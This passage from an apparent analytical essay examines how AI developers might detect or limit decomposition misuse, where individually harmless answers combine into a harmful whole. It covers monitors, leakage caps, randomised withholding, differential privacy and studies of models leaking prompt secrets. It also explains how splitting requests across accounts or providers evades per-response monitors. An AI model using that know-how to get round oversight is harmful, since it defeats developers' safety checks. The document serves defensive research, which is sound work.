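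The tests of monitors give some indirect evidence. In the clustering study, the ordinary monitor read conversations separately and still caught 75% of the attacks at the smaller scale, so most of those attacks had at least one piece that looked suspicious alone. Magnet's good results fit an accumulation model, but its test attacks came from expert lists of separate components, so treating those results as evidence that real misuse accumulates would be circular.

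Accumulation is probably more common, because most ordinary answers give some hint on their own, and the essay premises that Goodall and colleagues studied were mostly redundant. But the parts of a task can also depend on each other, like the digits of the bicycle lock, and they may have done so in the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

This conclusion is uncertain because of selection bias. Developers learn about misuse largely from what their monitors catch, and monitors that look for suspicious pieces will rarely catch pure synergy. If it is absent from the record, we can't tell whether it is rare or undetected.

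### The missing experiment

No published test shows whether interaction information would improve any of these monitors. Azarafrooz's comparison is the closest, because it changes what the model reads and keeps the model the same, but it doesn't control how the pieces of an attack combine. A direct test could use planted secrets like Maya's venue:

1. **Build sets of three answers with a known structure.** In the first type, the answers reveal the venue only together, like the remarks about the bus route. In the second, they give separate facts that add up. In the third, they use the same topics and wording but refer to different parties, so they reveal nothing.
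2. **Hide each set among 97 ordinary answers.** Spread them across separate conversations, with the questions that produced them, and draw new venues and details for every trial.
3. **Give every monitor the same rule and the same language model.** The rule is that the assistant must not reveal the venue. The monitors should include a per-response screen, a suspicion buffer, a retriever with a judge, a component counter and a reader of the whole set.
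4. **Add interaction information to one copy of the whole-set reader.** This copy also receives the joint information, the figures for each single answer and pair, and whole-minus-best-pair for any trio that the search finds.
5. **Equalise the cost.** Finding a trio among 100 answers takes up to 25 tests, and scoring its subsets takes eight more. The plain whole-set reader should therefore get 33 readings as well, and average its verdicts.
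6. **Equalise the false-alarm rate.** Set each monitor's threshold on separate benign histories so that it flags 1% of them, then compare detection for each type of set.

The third type is important because a monitor that only recognises the topic will flag it as often as it flags the first. The comparison should also show how the component counter's results change when the experts' list omits a fact.

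About 200 sets of each type would give an 80% chance of distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 90% one. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes more data. With 10,000 benign histories, a measured rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, whereas 28 benign cases are too few to distinguish 1% from zero.

The most important comparison is between the two whole-set readers. If they perform equally well on all three types, interaction information adds nothing to detection, though it could still help a reviewer see why a per-response screen missed the leak. If the reader with the extra figures does better only on the synergy sets, the value of those figures depends on how common synergy is in real misuse. A third reader given only the joint information would show whether any gain comes from the interaction or just from measuring the total.

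### Base rates

If malicious users are rare, a monitor that performs well in tests can still be wrong almost every time it flags someone. Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 86% of malicious users with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is better than the clustering monitor's test results. In a service with 100 million users, it would correctly flag about 860 users and wrongly flag about one million, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

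Published precision figures don't apply to real traffic because attacks make up a far larger share of the test sets. Magnet's precision of about 95% and recall of 75% on 336 test cases imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.6% if half the cases were attacks. At those rates, with one malicious user in 100,000, only about one flag in 5,000 would be correct.

The unit used to report false alarms also matters. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per request, a benign user who makes 100 requests would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

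The false-alarm rate would have to be below one in 100,000 for half of the flags to be correct at 86% detection. Adding a second check is more realistic. If a second monitor had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both monitors would flag about ten benign users in 100,000, and one in 15 of these joint flags would be correct. But two monitors that read the same text will often make the same mistake. An interaction score could serve as the second check because it measures something different from a suspicion score. It would need testing on users the first monitor had already flagged, since their answers will contain many related facts and the false-alarm rate is therefore likely to be higher among them than among all users.

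### Linking accounts, developers and histories

The per-user buffer and Magnet assume that all of a person's requests come from one account. Brown and colleagues note that opening more accounts takes time and money and may leave a pattern that a developer can detect. They suggest that developers could check users' identities, as banks do. Isak and Dressman leave other ways of linking accounts, such as payment methods and device identifiers, to future work.

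Grouping similar requests doesn't fully replace account linking. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no signal computed from the requests alone can show who combines the answers, so a monitor needs reliable account linking or some other independent evidence.

Interaction information has the same limit. If Maya receives one cake remark and a stranger receives the other, neither learns anything, but the score is the same as if Maya had received both, because the texts are the same. The score measures what a reader could learn from the whole set of texts, so it can't show that anyone received the whole set.

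Pooling too many accounts creates the opposite error. Accounts that share a network connection or device may belong to different people, such as coworkers or family members. The combined answers given to a million people would probably reveal almost any target on the list, even if no individual had more than a small part. An auditor should therefore report both the score and the evidence for treating several accounts as one reader.

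A person can also use several companies' models. If Maya gets one cake remark from each of two companies' assistants, neither company can find the leak by analysing only its own records, as with the two hospitals' anonymised records. Companies could share lists of components instead of full conversations, but they would still need a common way to identify the user, and the lists would still reveal what people had asked about.

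All of these monitors except the sequential one also require the developer to keep information after a conversation ends. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing among the unsolved problems for their bank of past questions. The amount of stored text varies widely. Magnet can keep a short row of yes-or-no entries for each user, although a model has to read every session to produce them. TwinGate keeps embeddings, and in its tests one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory held about 6 million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar entries let TwinGate work nearly as well with room for a quarter as many requests, which reduces the cost and the amount of personal data stored.

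An audit with planted secrets avoids this problem because the auditor writes the questions and doesn't use any real user's history. It can show, before anyone has misused them, that a model's answers leak information when combined. A developer still has to search real conversations to find out whether a particular person has collected those answers.

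## Limiting what each answer reveals, and the cost to ordinary users

A developer could limit how much any single answer reveals about the target instead of searching for harmful combinations. If each answer leaks at most a small amount ε, then 100 answers leak at most 100ε in total under certain conditions, which Glukhov and colleagues worked out.

Their cap has to work without any record of earlier answers, because a reader can ask each question in a fresh conversation. For k answers A₁ to A_k, their upper bound on the total leak is

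kε + Σ I(A_j; A₁, …, A_{j−1} | T),

where the sum runs from the second answer to the last. Each term in the sum measures how much the earlier answers tell someone who already knows the target about the next answer.

### Why a cap of zero can fail

For two answers, the second form of interaction information gives the exact total:

I(T;A,B) = I(T;A) + I(T;B) + I(A;B|T) − I(A;B).

The bound replaces each of the first two terms with ε, keeps the third and drops the fourth. Interaction information cannot exceed the third term, I(A;B|T), so the extra terms in the bound cover the synergy that a cap on single answers misses.

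Each of the two cake remarks gives Maya 0 bits about the venue, so both meet a cap of zero. The bound for the pair is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is how much she learns. With the three remarks about the cake and the two shops, the extra term is zero for the second remark and 1 bit for the third. A developer who checked only pairs of remarks for dependence would find none and miss the leak.

The bound can also be far too high. Suppose the assistant picks one of 16 greetings at random for each user and repeats it in every answer. The greeting is unrelated to the party, but it adds 4 bits to the bound for every answer after the first. Over 20 answers it adds 76 bits, although a user can learn at most 2 bits about the venue.

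The bound holds for mutual information, but Glukhov and colleagues state it for the average of their own leakage measure, which counts only changes of belief towards harmful answers. For that measure, the bound can fail. Suppose the boating lake has closed, the other three venues are equally likely, and only the rose garden counts as harmful. Maya asks in one conversation whether the party is at the museum café, and in another whether it is at the bowling alley. Each truthful reply leaks 0.195 bits on average. The venue determines both replies, so the extra term is zero and the bound is 0.39 bits, but together the replies leak 0.528 bits on average. The bound fails because the proof drops a term that is never negative when summed over every venue but can be negative when summed over only the harmful ones. A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore cap mutual information.

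### When the answers meet the conditions

Glukhov and colleagues point out that the extra terms vanish if the answers are deterministic or independent for someone who knows the target. They suggest this could happen when the target has a single true value and every answer is a deterministic function of it.

"You'll be outdoors" and "It's on the north bank" meet this condition because the venue determines both. The cake remarks don't, because they also depend on which shop is making the cake. Making the model always give the same reply to the same question wouldn't make them meet it, since the dependence comes from Maya's uncertainty about the shop, not from randomness in the model's wording.

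The developer could add the shop's location to the target, which would make both remarks functions of the target. But each remark would then reveal 1 bit about the enlarged target, so a strict cap would block a harmless fact about a cake shop.

Independence is no easier to achieve. Answers from separate conversations still draw on the same model's knowledge, and answers about the same project will often mention the same materials, people or steps. Real answers on one topic probably fail both conditions most of the time. The simple total of kε is safest for plain accumulation, where each answer reports a separate part of the target.

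### Withholding answers at random

To enforce a cap, Glukhov and colleagues adapt *randomised response*, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty message. The probability is

t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak),

or 1 if that is smaller.

Suppose one answer could reveal the venue, which is 2 bits, and the cap is 0.1 bits per answer. Then t = 0.1/2 = 0.05, so the system returns 5% of answers and withholds the rest. If an empty message has no value to the user, the assistant is 5% as useful as before. A cap on the total is stricter. If 20 answers together could reveal at most 0.1 bits, each could reveal only 0.005 bits, and the system would return one answer in 400.

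The value of t depends on the most revealing possible answer and is the same for everyone, so someone asking for a cake recipe also gets an empty message 95% of the time. The developer could exempt questions whose answers reveal nothing on their own, but that would exempt both cake remarks.

Random withholding works well against synergy if the reader gets only one attempt at each question. If the system returns half of all answers, usefulness falls by half, but Maya gets both cake remarks only a quarter of the time, so the average leak falls from 1 bit to 0.25 bits. For a leak that needs three answers, the average falls to 0.125 bits.

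Repeating a question undoes much of this protection. At t = 0.05, someone who asks the same question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the real answer at least once. The system could store its decision and reuse it whenever the question is repeated, but it would also have to recognise rewordings.

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) measured a similar effect for companies that disguise their figures before sending them to a language model. Sixty simulated firms each asked 16 questions involving the same price and cost. When the software drew a new disguise for every question, an attacker recovered the figures more accurately as the questions accumulated. When it reused one disguise, the attacker's accuracy stayed close to what a single question allowed. The figures leak through the questions here rather than the answers, but in both cases fresh randomness gives an attacker more samples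 to average.

### A limit on any method

Randomised response is a crude method, and a better one might withhold less. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also prove a limit for every method that meets the cap. The useful information a person gets from an answer can't exceed the sum of three amounts:

- the cap ε;
- whatever the person wants to know that the harmful target leaves open;
- whatever the answer reveals about harmless conclusions to the harmful question.

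If the developer has listed several harmful questions, the one that gives the smallest total sets the limit.

Suppose every venue counts as harmful, so the third amount is zero. A caterer who only needs to know which bank the party is on can learn at most 0.1 bits, because the venue determines the bank. A guest who wants to know the flavour of the cake faces almost no limit, because the venue doesn't determine the flavour. Randomised response would still withhold 95% of the guest's answers, so better methods could tell people like the guest much more. The caterer's answer contains 1 bit, so randomised response gives the caterer 0.05 bits on average, and a better method could at most double that.

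The result assumes that usefulness means information about one question, so it doesn't count the value of encouragement, better prose or working code, except where they carry that information. It also requires a probability for every combination of the user's question and the harmful one, which nobody has for real traffic. The main consequence of the bound is that if a legitimate user and an attacker need the same fact, no cap can give it to one and keep it from the other without a way to tell them apart.

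### Why differential privacy adds up

*Differential privacy* is an existing guarantee that still holds, with a looser limit, when results are combined. It requires a published result to be almost as likely with any one person's records as without them. In its simplest form, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so ε limits a ratio of probabilities, not a number of bits. If two releases use independent noise, the factors multiply to at most e^(2ε), and the limits add up to 2ε. Liu and Li show that the same addition works when several organisations each hold records on one person.

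Differential privacy works even for exclusive-or. With ε = 1, the standard method for publishing one bit flips it about 27% of the time. By the formula for noisy answers, two bits published this way reveal about 0.03 bits about the exclusive-or of the original bits, whereas the exact cake remarks reveal 1 bit. The exact remarks pass a cap of zero because neither on its own changes what Maya believes about the venue. They would fail differential privacy because each one changes completely when the underlying fact changes.

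Differential privacy makes no assumption about what an attacker already knows. Leakage caps on individual answers would also add up to a limit on the total if they held for every possible reader, including one who already had all the other answers, because by the chain rule the total is the sum of what each answer adds for a reader who has the earlier ones. But most informative answers supply a missing piece for some reader. The remark about the river gives 1 bit to anyone who knows where the cake comes from, so a cap of 0.1 bits would let through only one such remark in ten.

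Even a guarantee whose privacy losses can be added up across releases stops protecting people after enough releases. Liu and Li find that the number of noisy releases needed to identify one person among n grows in proportion to log n / ε². Halving ε therefore lets organisations make about four times as many releases before an attacker can identify someone.

Differential privacy doesn't transfer directly to dangerous knowledge, because it is designed to protect each person's records while letting researchers publish general facts. A fact of chemistry may appear in thousands of documents by different people, so removing any one person's documents would hardly change what a model learns. A model could therefore satisfy differential privacy and still explain the chemistry to anyone who asked.

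A developer could instead require the model's answers to be almost the same whether the fact were true or false. Every useful answer that depended on the fact, including a safety warning, would then need noise too. *Pufferfish privacy*, a more general framework, lets the designer choose which secrets to protect. But the designer also has to specify how those secrets relate to everything else a reader might know. Liu and Li describe this as difficult even for networks of organisations that share data.

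### Secrets that leak through ordinary answers

A cap also assumes that the developer can measure what an answer leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a secret affects answers that never mention it. The researchers gave eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a random number and told them to keep it private. All eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers then gave them ordinary tasks, such as listing random numbers or writing a recipe, and trained a small language model to guess the secret from the replies. For each combination of model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each task.

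With two-digit secrets, the trained reader recovered every test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 44% from Claude Opus 4.6 when the tasks were fixed and 82% when each new task depended on the digits already guessed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapting the tasks this way lowered recovery from 44% to 23%. Two of the eight models leaked nothing detectable at four digits or more. Control readers trained on shuffled secrets did almost no better than chance.

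The leak probably happens because a model avoids the number it is protecting. Other numbers of the same length in the model's context didn't leak, and models that avoided the secret more tended to leak more, though that correlation comes mostly from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Stronger instructions could make the leak worse. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reader guessed 64% of digits correctly under a long, formal confidentiality policy and 5% under a single short sentence. Random guessing would get 10% right.

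Fairoze and colleagues report the best result over different numbers of queries, not a curve, so the study doesn't show how quickly the leak grew. A simple calculation suggests how it could grow. Suppose an assistant protects a number between 00 and 99 and lists random two-digit numbers, never including the protected one. Each listed number rules out one possibility, which is worth log₂(100/99), or about 0.0145 bits, well below a cap of 0.1. But after about 513 numbers, on average, the secret is the only one that hasn't appeared. The numbers are independent for someone who knows the secret, so the extra terms in the bound are zero and the caps do add up, but their sum is large enough to allow the whole secret to leak. Keeping the total below 1 bit would mean stopping after 68 numbers.

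Text can leak information, just as numbers can. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked for a story that didn't hint at it. A second model, shown two stories, matched the word to the right one up to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When GPT-5.4 was told to avoid anything associated with the word, its stories led the second model to the wrong choice 91% of the time, so reversing that choice would have been right just as often. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because the models used the same stock jokes whatever the word was.

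These experiments used secrets in the prompt, so they don't measure how much hazardous knowledge from training leaks. They are more relevant to an audit with planted secrets. Telling a model to protect the secret may itself create a leak, so the auditor should include trials without that instruction. The measured leak also depends on the reader. When Fairoze and colleagues tried to detect which personal memories had been in a model's context, their trained reader's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 32 percentage points. The gap was 6 points for a general model that looked for explicit mentions. A developer who relied on the general model to set a cap would underestimate the leak several times over.

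### Choosing a response to a flag

A cap on what each answer reveals would make most assistants useless if it were strict enough to be safe, so a developer will probably let the assistant answer most questions normally and intervene only when a combination looks dangerous. The type of combination affects what withholding one answer achieves.

| Two answers | Bits together | Bits if the developer withholds one |
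|---|---|---|
| Two ways of saying "outdoors" | 1 | 1 |
| "Outdoors" and "on the north bank" | 2 | 1 |
| The two cake remarks | 1 | 0 |

When a leak comes from synergy between two answers, withholding either one prevents the whole leak, so an auditor who finds the pair before release can withhold the one that ordinary users need less. In live use, the system has already given the first answer, so it can withhold only the second.

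A refusal can also reveal information. If the assistant refuses to say whether the party is in the rose garden only when it is there, the refusal reveals the venue. The decision to refuse should therefore depend on the question and the earlier answers, not on the true answer. Randomised response avoids this problem because it chooses at random which answers to withhold.

A less specific answer inconveniences the user less than a refusal. "The cake is sorted" is enough for most guests. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) tested automatic rewriting with 13 models whose answers contained sensitive information. Rewriting reduced the leak rate from 0.78 to 0.51, while the average usefulness score fell by 9.8%, from 6.04 to 5.45. That is a fairly good trade-off, but about half the answers still leaked. A rewriter that sees one answer at a time would also have nothing to remove from either cake remark.

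Vague answers work best when the user doesn't need the sensitive detail. In *SNEAK* (2026), models had to write messages that let an ally identify a secret but kept an outsider from inferring it. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the outsider more, and no model consistently helped the ally a lot while revealing little to the outsider.

Human reviewers can catch a model's errors, but only if there are few enough cases to review. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million users, one monitor wrongly flagged about a million people. Reviewing each of them for ten minutes would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. If a second, independent check cut the list to about 10,700 users, one person could review it in a year. The reviewer would still see only text, which can be identical for a researcher and an attacker.

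Verified access addresses that problem by checking the user's identity. A developer could give detailed answers on a sensitive subject to people with a confirmed identity and a relevant job, and less specific answers to everyone else. Verification also links a person's accounts, which makes it easier to tell whether one person received the whole combination. But it excludes students, independent researchers and people whose employers the developer doesn't recognise from the detailed answers, and a verified user can pass those answers on.

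There is a strong case for not restricting most flagged users. If fewer than one in 1,000 is malicious, refusing them all is worthwhile only if stopping one attacker outweighs the harm of wrongly refusing more than 1,000 other people. Some of those people may be working on treatments or defences, which require much the same knowledge as an attack. Refusing also achieves little if an attacker can get the same answers from an open-weight model.

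For a few targets, such as weapons that could kill thousands of people, stopping one attacker could easily outweigh 1,000 refusals, or far more. Refusals also burden legitimate users less if the developer withholds only the answer that completes the combination and offers review or verified access, instead of closing the account. A refusal therefore seems justified when the possible harm is extreme and the combined answers would help an attacker significantly more than free models do. For most other targets, the developer should probably answer, perhaps with less detail, because the certain inconvenience to legitimate users outweighs the small chance of stopping an attacker.
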